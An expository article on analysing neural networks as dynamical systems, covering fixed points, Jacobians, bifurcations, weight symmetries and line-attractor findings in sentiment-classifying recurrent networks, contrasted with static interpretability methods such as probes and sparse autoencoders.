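# Dynamical-systems analysis of neural networks as an alternative to static interpretability methods

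## States, trajectories and what counts as a static method

Dynamical-systems analysis of a neural network is the study of how the network's internal activity changes from one step of a computation to the next. Its tools come from the branch of mathematics that describes pendulums and planetary orbits. It is part of interpretability, which is research into how trained networks produce their outputs. In most interpretability work on large language models, researchers instead inspect the numbers the network learned during training, or collect the activity that many inputs produce and look for patterns in it.

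Dynamical-systems analysis and static methods both deal with a network's weights and activations. Weights are numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from one sentence or image to the next. The network's state is the full list of its activations at one moment. The state, the weights and the next input together determine what the network computes next.

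*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), a review of dynamical-systems analysis in neuroscience, introduces the idea with a pendulum. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its position and its velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving left or right. With position on one axis and velocity on the other, each possible state is a point in a plane, called the state space. As the pendulum swings, this point traces a trajectory. The same definitions apply to a network with 1,000 activations, whose state space has 1,000 axes.

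### Two update rules

A recurrent network (RNN) takes in a sequence one item at a time and updates its state by

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

where h(t) is the state at step t, x(t) is the input arriving at that step and F is the update that the weights define. In a common version, F multiplies the state by one matrix of weights and the input by another, adds the results and squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

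A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token up through a stack of layers. This vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

Here l counts layers. The addition f_l comes from two components. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that unrolling this formula gives the starting vector plus everything that the earlier layers added. Because attention reads from other tokens, the vector at a single token does not determine its own next value. The state is therefore, strictly, the whole array of vectors, one for each token, though many studies follow only the last token's vector.

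### A picture in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the basic vocabulary with a system of two numbers, a and b. The first changes at the rate (1 − a²)b, and the second at the rate a/2 − b. Both rates are zero at three points in the (a, b) plane: the origin, (1, ½) and (−1, −½). These are the fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged.

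Trajectories that start near (1, ½) converge to it, and those that start near (−1, −½) converge to that point, so both points are attractors. The origin is a saddle. Trajectories approach it along one line, which runs roughly from upper left to lower right, and leave it along another. Two states just on opposite sides of the first line end at different attractors. A network built this way could remember one bit, for instance whether the last signal was positive or negative.

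The Jacobian makes this exact. It is the matrix saying how a small change in each number alters the rate of change of each number. Calculus gives these values:

| Fixed point | Effect on the rate of a (from a, from b) | Effect on the rate of b (from a, from b) | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), saddle | 0, 1 | ½, −1 | about 0.37 and −1.37 |
| (1, ½) and (−1, −½), attractors | −1, 0 | ½, −1 | −1 and −1 |

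Pollock (2020), in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, a tutorial given at MIT, explains eigenvalues without assuming much mathematics. A small disturbance along one of a matrix's eigenvectors travels in a straight line, and the eigenvalue is the rate at which it grows (if positive) or decays (if negative). Complex eigenvalues mean that the disturbance rotates. Linearization replaces the true update with its Jacobian at a chosen state and holds only near that state. At the saddle, it predicts endless growth, whereas the real trajectory soon bends towards an attractor and stops.

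The table also shows how reading formulas or weights alone can mislead. The influence of b on a is 1 at the origin and 0 at both attractors, although the formula is the same at all three points. This is why the operating regime, the range of states and inputs that occur when a network is used, matters so much to this kind of analysis.

In a network that updates in discrete steps, the Jacobian describes how a small change in the present state (or input) alters the next state, and the border between growth and decay lies at an eigenvalue of size 1 instead of 0. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in roughly 9.5 steps, which is its time constant; with 0.99, the time constant is about 100 steps. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the disturbance persists, and a continuous row of such fixed points forms a line attractor. A network can store a quantity, such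 as a running total, as its position along this line. Training seldom produces anything so exact, but Sussillo and Barak point out that few realistic tasks need infinite memory, so a slow point, where the state barely moves, is often good enough. For trajectories that never settle, the Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which two neighbouring trajectories separate (positive) or converge (negative).

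Fixed points also depend on the input, so a description of a network's attractor is incomplete without the input that it occurs under. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce a sine wave whose frequency is set by a constant input, and the network's fixed points do not exist without that input. More generally, Vyas and colleagues explain that a steady input can move a network to another part of its state space, where it responds differently to other inputs.

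### What plays the part of time

In a recurrent network, time is the sequence of steps. The network applies the same F at every step, with a new input each time, so the concepts above apply without adjustment.

Within a single pass through a transformer, the layers can serve as time steps. In a standard transformer, the update rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights (models that repeat one block are the exception). The text enters only once, before the first layer, and the trajectory is short, with 32 layers in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) justifies the dynamical reading by noting that the residual update has the form of an Euler step, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) traces that view to mathematical work from 2017 and 2018. The equivalence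 is correct but proves little by itself, because any sequence of vectors can be written as "the previous one plus a change", and the formula doesn't guarantee that the changes are small or vary smoothly from layer to layer. Trajectories and layer-by-layer Jacobians make sense even without that guarantee. "Fixed point" and "attractor" are looser terms here, since layer 11 may greatly change a state that layer 10 leaves alone.

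Tokens are the remaining candidate for the time step. When a language model writes, it produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The weights are the same for every token, so the update rule is constant, as in a recurrent network. But the state grows with the text, because attention can draw on what the model computed for all the earlier tokens. A single vector followed from token to token is therefore only part of the state. The choice of each token is also usually partly random, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge even without an unstable direction.

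In machine learning, "dynamics" can also refer to how weights change during training. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel et al., 2025) covers both training, where the state is the list of weights, and the analysis of trained networks, where the weights are fixed and the activations change.

### Static methods

A static method analyses weights, or activations taken one at a time, without modelling how one state leads to the next. Shuffling the collected activations and rerunning the analysis is a quick test for methods that work on activations. If the result stays the same, it did not depend on the order in which the network passed through those states.

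The most literal static method is reading the weights. For example, a researcher can treat the network as a graph whose links are its weights and look for clusters. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) cites work of this kind that found trained networks cluster more readily than untrained ones. Reading weights has the advantage that it needs no data and isn't tied to particular inputs.

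A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations at one layer. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can read. This does not show that the network itself uses the information, and Barez and colleagues treat probing as correlational unless an intervention supports it.

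Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction in state space and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum

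h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where the φs are directions from a large learned dictionary and, for any one h, nearly all the αs are zero. Researchers then work out what a direction stands for, typically by looking at the texts that activate it most. The method has recovered millions of features from large models, many of them much easier to name than single neurons, and some that change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them. Barez and colleagues also warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role. An ordinary SAE passes the shuffling test, as a probe does: its training data are an unordered pile of vectors.

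### Methods in between

Activation patching does not fit that description. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the activations at the same layer and token with the saved ones, and lets the computation continue. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the patched activations carried information that the model uses to answer. Patching shows how a change at one point affects the rest of the computation, which is very close to what a Jacobian describes. For a small enough patch, the product of the remaining layers' Jacobians predicts the effect.

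Circuit tracing also follows how parts of a network influence one another. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads, or features like those an SAE finds, and its edges show which node feeds which. Some methods look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a set of prompts. Others take a single prompt and trace how features at each layer contribute to the next word. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods explain how a single token is produced, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

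*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) describes circuit analysis as being about "who" and trajectory geometry as being about "how the whole system moves". The difference is one of degree, because a circuit's edges are also claims about how activity moves. A traced circuit describes the route of influence on particular prompts, while a dynamical analysis aims to describe what happens to a whole neighbourhood of states, including ones that no prompt in the sample produced, and where the process leads if it continues. The results of a dynamical analysis are harder to interpret, since an eigenvector has no label for what it represents. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a study of faulty reasoning in language models, reports that the displacement from layer to layer does not fully determine the computation,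 so it also uses where the states lie, which is the kind of information a probe reads.

### Where the approach came from

The idea of computation as movement towards an attractor is older than most of the static methods. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network of on/off neurons that stores memories as stable states. The weight between two neurons goes up by one for every stored pattern in which they agree and down by one for every pattern in which they differ. At random moments, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and switches on or off accordingly. When the network starts from a damaged copy of a memory, it tends to return to the original. With 30 neurons and five memories, it reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when up to five neurons were wrong. From random starts, about 85% of runs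 ended in assigned memories. Although Hopfield had set every weight by an explicit formula, another 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning" that he had not chosen.

In 1991, Jeffrey Elman tracked the hidden states of a small trained recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word. Barez and colleagues now count that work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. Sussillo and Barak proposed a more systematic approach in 2013. They observed that training specifies what a network should do but not how, which leaves the trained network a black box. To understand it, they proposed searching numerically for its fixed and slow points and linearizing the dynamics around them.

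Neuroscientists were making a parallel argument about brains. The usual approach treated each neuron's firing rate as a function of external variables, such as hand speed. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) instead used the equation ṙ = f(r) + u, in which the rate of change of the whole population's activity r depends on that activity and on an external input u. They found that when monkeys reach for targets, the population state rotates briefly, in the same direction whichever way the arm moves. The plane of rotation captured an average of 28% of the variance in the data.

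The finding drew a challenge that is also relevant to later work with language models. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, showed that simulated neurons tuned only to hand velocity also produce rotations if their delays relative to the movement vary. Rotations alone were therefore not enough to establish a dynamical system. They built a null model, a simpler process that shows how much of a pattern needs no special explanation, by shuffling each neuron's data between reach conditions while keeping the overall relationships among neurons. The dynamical account did better than tuning on this stricter test.

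In 2019 and 2023, theorists described transformers as differential equations or as systems of interacting particles. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B across its layers, much as neuroscientists record a population of neurons over time. They acknowledged that transformers lack the inherent time-evolving dynamics of recurrent networks. Their 2026 paper computed exact Jacobians at every layer of three language models.

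## What weights and single activations leave undetermined: the mathematical argument

A network's weights define its update for every possible state and input, including many that never occur in use. The case against relying on weights alone is that the same update rule can behave very differently in different operating regimes. This can happen even in a network with a single artificial neuron, or unit.

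### One unit with a constant weight

Let the unit's state be a number h, and let its next state be

h' = tanh(1.5h + u).

The unit feeds back on itself with a weight of 1.5, and the input u is constant for now. The function tanh is the usual choice for squashing numbers into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 for large positive or negative numbers.

With one unit, the Jacobian is a single number, the slope of the update. At a fixed point, where h' = h, it equals 1.5(1 − h²). If u = 0, there are three fixed points. The slope at h = 0 is 1.5, so the smallest disturbance sends the unit away from that point. The other two, near 0.86 and −0.86, are attractors with a slope of about 0.39. The unit converges to 0.86 from any positive start and to −0.86 from any negative one, so it can store one bit for as long as the input stays at zero.

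As a positive input grows, the lower attractor moves up and the unstable point moves down until they meet. They meet where the slope is 1, which requires h² = 1/3, so h ≈ −0.577. Substituting that into the fixed-point equation gives u ≈ 0.208. For any larger input, only the upper attractor remains. This kind of qualitative change is called a bifurcation.

| Constant input u | Attractors | Slope at each |
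|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 and −0.86 | 0.39 and 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 and −0.80 | 0.30 and 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

At u = 1, a disturbance near the attractor shrinks by 96% in a single step. But a unit that was holding −0.86 takes four steps to reach 0.98, passing through −0.28, 0.52 and 0.95. If the input returns to zero after one step, the unit is still negative and falls back to −0.86, but after two steps it is positive and the stored bit has flipped. At u = 0.3, the unit needs nine steps to get past zero, because it barely moves in the region where the lower attractor used to be.

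The weight is 1.5 throughout, so someone who knew only the weight could not tell whether the unit is a one-bit memory or a relay that passes on its latest input.

The effect also occurs when the input varies. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, fed random inputs to a tanh unit with a weight of 1.01, whose attractors without input lie near 0.17 and −0.17. When the inputs stayed within 0.0006 of zero, ten different starting states settled into two separate responses. With inputs of up to 0.01, all ten converged on a single response, which kept switching between values near the two former attractors. With inputs of up to 0.05, the single response wandered around zero. They calculated a threshold of about 0.0007 for the change from two responses to one.

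Another of their examples shows that even the weights and inputs together may not determine the response. One of its two units has a weight of 1.5, as above, and receives inputs that jump at random between 0.15 and −0.15, always below the threshold of 0.208. Every such input sequence has two stable responses, and which one occurs depends on the starting state. In a slowed-down simulation, Ceni and colleagues started two runs very close to the boundary between the responses. The runs started 10⁻¹¹ apart, too close to distinguish in a snapshot accurate to ten decimal places. They stayed together for about 230 steps and then went to different responses.

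Changing the weight can have the same effect as changing the input. At a constant input of 0.2, a unit with a weight of 1.5 has two attractors and a unit with a weight of 1.45 has only one, so similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour near a threshold. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues note in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) that a piecewise constant input can be treated as an extra parameter. They credit Kenji Doya with first pointing out that training can push even a one-unit network through a bifurcation. In an example from an appendix to *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019), training tries to move a stable state to −0.25 and keeps lowering the weight until that state disappears.

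### Many units

In a network of many tanh units, h' = tanh(Wh + Vu), where the matrix W holds the weights between units and V the weights from the inputs. The Jacobian with respect to the state is

J = SW.

S is a diagonal matrix that multiplies row i of the weight matrix by the current slope of unit i, 1 − (h'ᵢ)². If a unit's next state is close to 1 or −1, its row almost vanishes, however large its weights. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, distinguish this Jacobian for the state from the Jacobian for the input, which also depends on the chosen state and input. Here the input Jacobian is SV, so a saturated unit barely responds to either its neighbours or the input.

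The ReLU is a simpler nonlinearity that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this scaling factor is either 1 or 0. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is the weight matrix with the inactive units masked out. Masking sets their rows to zero if the ReLU comes after the weights, and their columns if it comes before. As Eisenmann and colleagues explain, M units give up to 2^M masks, each belonging to a region of state space in which the update is exactly linear. A network with 16 units can have up to 65,536 masks.

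A two-unit network is enough to show how much the mask matters. Suppose h' = ReLU(Wh + u), where W = [[½, −1], [1, ½]].

| Active units | Effective matrix (row 1; row 2) | Eigenvalues | A small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ½, −1; 1, ½ | ½ + i and ½ − i | Rotates and grows by 12% a step |
| Only unit 1 | ½, −1; 0, 0 | ½ and 0 | Eventually halves at each step |
| Only unit 2 | 0, 0; 1, ½ | ½ and 0 | Eventually halves at each step |
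| Neither | 0, 0; 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | Disappears at once |

An eigenvalue analysis of W itself gives the top row, which is correct only while both units are active. Examining each mask separately can also mislead. Suppose the input silences unit 1 at one step and unit 2 at the next. A disturbance in unit 1 passes to unit 2 at full strength, then returns to unit 1 at full strength with its sign reversed. The product of the two effective matrices therefore has an eigenvalue of −1, and the disturbance never dies out if the input keeps alternating this way. Yet each matrix alone has a largest eigenvalue of ½, which would suggest that disturbances shrink to a quarter of their size over the two steps.

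Such differences also occur in trained networks. In a discussion of *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, one reader reported that the largest eigenvalue of the masked map in a 432-parameter network was between 0.76 and 1.05 for one order of inputs and between 1.37 and 2.91 for the other.

### Different weights, same computation

The same weights can produce different behavior, and networks can also behave identically despite having different weights. The simplest example is renumbering the units of a hidden layer. If a researcher moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, the network still computes the same function. A layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

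ReLU units allow another change that preserves the network's output. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes it as multiplying all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights by a positive number and dividing its incoming weights by the same number. The two steps cancel because dividing a ReLU's input by a positive number divides its output by that number.

In *Synaptic balancing*, Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021) proved the corresponding result for recurrent networks. For example, two ReLU units in a loop might have a weight of 2 from unit 1 to unit 2 and a weight of 0.1 back. Dividing unit 2's input weights by about 4.47 and multiplying its output weights by the same number makes both loop weights about 0.447. This also divides unit 2's activity by 4.47, but the network's output stays the same for every input. A researcher who ranks connections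 by size would find a strong link and a weak one in the original network, but two equal links in the rescaled one.

Rescaling never creates or removes a connection or changes its sign, and it leaves the eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix unchanged. The two versions can also respond differently to noise. Stock and colleagues measure sensitivity to noise partly by the sum of the squared weights, each scaled by the slope of the sending unit. While both units are active, that sum is 4.01 for the lopsided loop and 0.40 for the balanced one. Stock and colleagues also simulated two networks whose outputs were identical without noise, and found that the outputs differed when they added the same kind of noise to the hidden units.

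The argument from redundancy is weaker for networks of tanh units than for linear ones. Albertini and Sontag's *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* proves that, outside a negligible set of special cases, two continuous-time recurrent tanh networks that respond identically to all inputs have the same weights, apart from the order of the units and a reversal of all signs at some of them. A single unit that outputs c·tanh(bu) illustrates why. If another unit, with weights b* and c*, gives the same output for every u, equal slopes at zero require cb = c*b*, and equal third derivatives there require cb³ = c*b*³. Dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b*², so the weights can differ only in sign. Without the tanh, only the product cb would matter, and the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) would be indistinguishable. In a linear network with many units, any invertible change of coordinates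 gives another set of weights with the same behaviour.

But the theorem assumes that two networks respond identically to every possible input, and training tests only some inputs. Two networks can agree on a task, disagree on inputs that the task never presents, and have weights that no reordering of units would match. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that harder tasks make trained networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike.

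### What it means for two networks to have the same dynamics

A comparison of dynamics needs a definition of sameness that ignores how the units happen to be numbered or scaled. Suppose that one network updates its state by F and another by G. Their dynamics are equivalent if there is an invertible map g from the states of the first to the states of the second such that

g(F(h, u)) = G(g(h), u).

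Updating the state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating. Reordering and rescaling are both translations of this kind. If g and its inverse are continuous, g maps fixed points to fixed points and attractors to attractors. If both are also smooth, the Jacobians at corresponding fixed points have the same eigenvalues, so the time constants are also the same.

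The difference between continuous and smooth equivalence matters for studying memory, because continuous equivalence does not preserve time constants. The updates h' = 0.9h and h' = 0.5h are equivalent in the continuous sense, since both shrink everything to zero without changing its sign, but the time constant of the first is more than six times as long. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Smith and colleagues give as the theoretical support for linearization, guarantees only continuous equivalence. Under the theorem, the nonlinear dynamics near a fixed point are qualitatively the same as the linearized ones if none of the eigenvalues lie on the border between growth and decay. The fixed points of a line attractor have an eigenvalue exactly on that border, so the theorem does not cover them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap but write that it has not been a major problem in practice.

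Distances, angles and speeds in state space are not generally preserved when one network's states are mapped onto another's. The trajectories of Stock and colleagues' paired networks differ by a scale factor for each unit, so a measurement such as "the state moves twice as far at step 5 as at step 4" can be true of one network and false of the other. The number of attractors is more likely to be the same in both.

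Albertini and Sontag mention a more general result from control theory. Under suitable conditions on how inputs affect the state and how the state affects the outputs, a smooth translation relates any two networks with the same input–output behaviour. The result guarantees that the translation exists, but not that anyone can find or interpret it.

### Does the dynamical description add anything?

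One objection is that the weights already contain all of this information. Given the weights, the starting state and the inputs, one can compute every later state exactly, or its probability if the process is random. With the distribution of inputs as well, one can compute how often each regime occurs. Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm supports the objection, because it searches for a ReLU network's fixed points and cycles using its weights and biases, without any recorded activity. This is possible because finding a fixed point for a given mask only requires solving a linear equation and checking that the solution has that mask.

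The objection is right that a dynamical description contains nothing that the weights and inputs do not determine, so it has to be valuable as a better summary. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) call a network's parameters "a complete but poor representation" of it and give a good example of what a summary can do. They trained a recurrent network of 100 ReLU units to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training sequences had at most ten digits, yet such a network answered correctly for sequences of up to 10,000 digits.

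The network's 10,000 recurrent weights do not make it apparent why it succeeds on sequences of 10,000 digits. van Rossem and Saxe recorded the network's state after each sequence and noted which state followed when the next digit was 0 or 1. Early in training, the states formed a branching tree with a separate state for each sequence. Later, states began to merge. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two states required the same answers whatever digits came next. Once every transition led to a state already recorded, longer sequences could not produce new states. The recorded states and transitions therefore explain the success at 10,000 digits. The positions of the states alone would not have been enough to explain it, and van Rossem and Saxe make the same point about studying the geometry of activations without the operations that act on them.

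A linear summary can also lose a lot of information. Linearizing the one-unit example (with u = 0) around its upper attractor predicts that a state of −0.5 will move to about 0.32, but it actually moves to −0.64 and ends up at the other attractor. Smith and colleagues point out that in larger networks it can be unclear which fixed point to linearize around. When they ran the standard linear approximation forward for many steps, its errors accumulated until it diverged from the real trajectory, so for their comparison they had to restart it from the true state at every step.

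Another objection is that recurrence is only a matter of presentation. Unrolling a recurrent network that runs for ten steps gives a feedforward network, one without loops, with ten layers that have identical weights. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) accept this equivalence but stress its practical limits. The unrolled copy has a fixed depth, whereas the original can run for as long as needed, and the copy can be too deep to build. To handle 10,000 digits, an unrolled copy of the parity network would need 10,000 layers and, if each layer stored its own weights, 100 million recurrent weights instead of the original's 10,000.

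Unrolling changes very little for interpretability, though. Each layer of the copy has the same activations as the original at the corresponding step, so the copy keeps the trajectory and all the Jacobians. But unrolling hides the fact that the layers share one rule. Without that fact, there is no reason to ask where the process would lead at step 11, and "attractor" has no clear meaning.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) make a stronger claim in *The Unfolding Argument*, a paper in the debate about theories of consciousness. Large enough networks can imitate any input–output function as closely as desired (universal approximation), so they argue that for any recurrent network there is a feedforward one that behaves the same way, though it may need many more neurons. The feedforward network need not be an unrolled copy, and its internal states may not resemble the original's. This counts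 against inferring dynamics from behaviour, but not against measuring them. In a control experiment in Thornhill (2026), *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, a measure based on eigenvalues distinguished recurrent from feedforward networks even when their accuracy was matched.

These objections leave a limited claim, which is that each method relies on incomplete evidence. An analysis of weights that ignores the inputs provides the update rule but not the states where the network applies it. A probe or a sparse autoencoder is trained on activations that occurred, so it reflects the operating regime, but it doesn't describe what follows from them. In the one-unit example, a state of 0.52 leads to 0.86 if the input is 0, but to −0.22 if the input is −1, after which the unit soon settles near −0.99.

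### Where the weights are enough

Some conclusions follow from the weights in every regime. In a tanh or ReLU network, the slope of the activation function lies between 0 and 1, so an entry of the Jacobian never exceeds the corresponding weight in magnitude and never has the opposite sign. If one unit has no connection to another, no input can make the first directly influence the second. These conclusions apply only to a single step, because over several steps influences arrive along different routes and may cancel. They also do not carry over to attention in a transformer, where the mixing between tokens depends on the text.

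Ceni and colleagues consider a more powerful result about stability, which depends on the norm of the recurrent weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If the norm of a tanh network is 0.9, every step brings any two states at least 10% closer together, whatever input they share, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. After 44 steps, the distance between them is less than 1% of what it was. The network therefore has exactly one stable response to each input sequence. The proof covers infinitely many sequences that nobody has tried, which no number of recorded trajectories could do.

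When the norm is above 1, the weights alone no longer determine whether the network has a single response to an input. Ceni and colleagues also proved that large enough inputs force a single response whatever the recurrent weights are, provided every unit receives some input and the inputs are not close to certain directions that leave some unit undriven. Smaller inputs may allow several responses, as in the one-unit example. The simple proof also covers only a restricted group of networks. A network that must hold a bit indefinitely under a constant input needs at least two attractors for that input, which a norm below 1 rules out.

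## Recurrent networks trained on known tasks: finding the fixed points

Algebra gives every fixed point of a single unit. Finding the fixed points of a trained network with hundreds of units requires a numerical search, usually with the method that Sussillo and Barak proposed in 2013. Researchers have mostly tested this method on fairly small recurrent networks trained on tasks they chose themselves, so that they could compare the mechanism they found with what the task requires.

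### The search

Simulation alone finds only some of the fixed points. A network left to run without input may settle at an attractor, and running the update backwards can lead to a point that repels in every direction. Neither finds a saddle, and saddles often decide which attractor a trajectory reaches. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimization. For a network with N units and the update F, the quantity to minimize is

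q(h) = (1/N) |h − F(h, 0)|²,

which is the mean squared change of a unit in one step without input. It is zero at every fixed point, whether stable or not, and small at slow points. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs and save a random sample of the states it visits.
2. From each saved state, adjust h by gradient descent to reduce q. The weights stay as they are.
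3. Keep the end points where q is below a threshold.
4. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian for the state and the Jacobian for the input.
5. Calculate the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the state Jacobian, and compare what they predict with the network's real trajectories.

Starting the search from states the network has visited keeps it close to the operating regime. A typical threshold for q is 10⁻⁸, so the root-mean-square change of a unit is at most 0.0001 per step. At that rate, a unit would drift by less than 0.02 in 175 steps.

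Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum where q is above zero. Sussillo and Barak call this a ghost, because it can mark where a fixed point would exist if the weights or the input were slightly different. The one-unit network with a weight of 1.5 has a ghost near h = −0.64 when F includes a constant input of 0.3. The state moves by only 0.06 per step there.

Linearization works near a slow point wherever the linear term is larger than both the drift at the point itself and the error from curvature. An exact fixed point has no drift, so linearization always works in some neighbourhood of it. Around a slow point, the region where it works is more like a ring, because drift dominates very close to the point and curvature dominates far away.

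Sussillo and Barak first tried the method on a trained network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Another 16 lay between the attractors and were saddles with one unstable direction. The remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

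They then checked whether the network uses the saddles. They took a pulse that flips one bit and varied its size from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to a saddle, until it went to the other attractor instead of returning to the first.

Slow points mattered more in a network of 100 units that had to output the average of the last two pulses. This task requires storing two continuous quantities, and Sussillo and Barak found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two exact fixed points. The state drifted slowly across the sheet. They ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds to trace this drift, while a normal trial took about 30 seconds.

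### How long an input lasts

Once the search has found a fixed point h*, linearization gives a formula for how much of an input survives. Let Δh be the displacement of the state from h*, J the state Jacobian and B the input Jacobian, both computed at h* with zero input. For small displacements and inputs,

Δh(t) ≈ J Δh(t−1) + B x(t).

An input x that arrives while the network is at h* displaces the state by Bx. Each later step multiplies this displacement by J, so after k more steps it is JᵏBx. Because the approximation is linear, the effects of successive inputs add up.

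Eigenvectors make Jᵏ easy to calculate. A typical J has N right eigenvectors r₁, r₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … If they form the columns of a matrix, the rows of its inverse are the left eigenvectors ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … The displacement after k steps is then

JᵏBx = λ₁ᵏ (ℓ₁ · Bx) r₁ + λ₂ᵏ (ℓ₂ · Bx) r₂ + …

Each term describes one mode of the network. The number ℓ₁ · Bx is how much of the input enters mode 1, λ₁ᵏ is the fraction left after k steps, and r₁ is the direction in which the remainder appears.

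The left and right eigenvectors of a mode can point in different directions. In a two-unit network with J = [[1, ½], [0, ½]], the mode with eigenvalue 1 has the right eigenvector (1, 0) and the left eigenvector (1, 1). An input that sets the displacement to (0, 1) is orthogonal to the memory direction (1, 0), but the displacement then moves to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0). The network therefore stores the whole input in the unit that did not receive it. The left eigenvector gives the amount stored, (1, 1) · (0, 1) = 1.

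Setting |λ|ᵏ equal to e^(−k/τ) and solving for τ converts an eigenvalue λ into a time constant, τ = 1/|ln|λ||. The outer absolute value keeps τ positive for modes that grow. The following table applies this formula to a text of 175 words, the average length of the Yelp reviews in the next study.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Share of a signal left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | about one hundred-millionth |
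| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% |

The small difference between an eigenvalue of 0.99 and one of 0.999 determines whether the first sentence of a review still affects the network's output at the end.

### Counting words along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analysed networks that read a text word by word and then classify it as positive or negative. They trained a plain RNN and three gated architectures (the LSTM, the GRU and the Update Gate RNN), in which learned gates control how much of the state each step overwrites. The datasets were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

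Their main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. A plot of its units' activity over time looks like noise. To simplify this activity, they collected the network's states from 1,000 test reviews and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, far fewer than in an untrained network.

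The fixed-point search then returned about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, spread along a nearly straight line. The line pointed in nearly the same direction as the readout weights, which turn the state into a prediction. When the researchers started the network from a randomly chosen state it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. At each point, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of around 100, and the rest decayed faster. Only a few modes could therefore carry information from the beginning of a review to its end.

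The input Jacobian showed that positive words such as "great" displaced the state one way, negative words displaced it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The left eigenvector of the slowest mode separated the positive from the negative words at every fixed point, and its right eigenvector pointed along the line. The state's position on the line was essentially a running count of positive minus negative words.

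"Line attractor" is an approximate description here. A network with a slowest eigenvalue of 0.999 might have only one exact fixed point, and the search would still return a row of points. In a network of 100 units, any state within a distance of 1 from the fixed point along the slow direction has a q of at most 10⁻⁸. The approximation makes little difference over 175 words, but the 500 points are not evidence that the network's memory lasts indefinitely.

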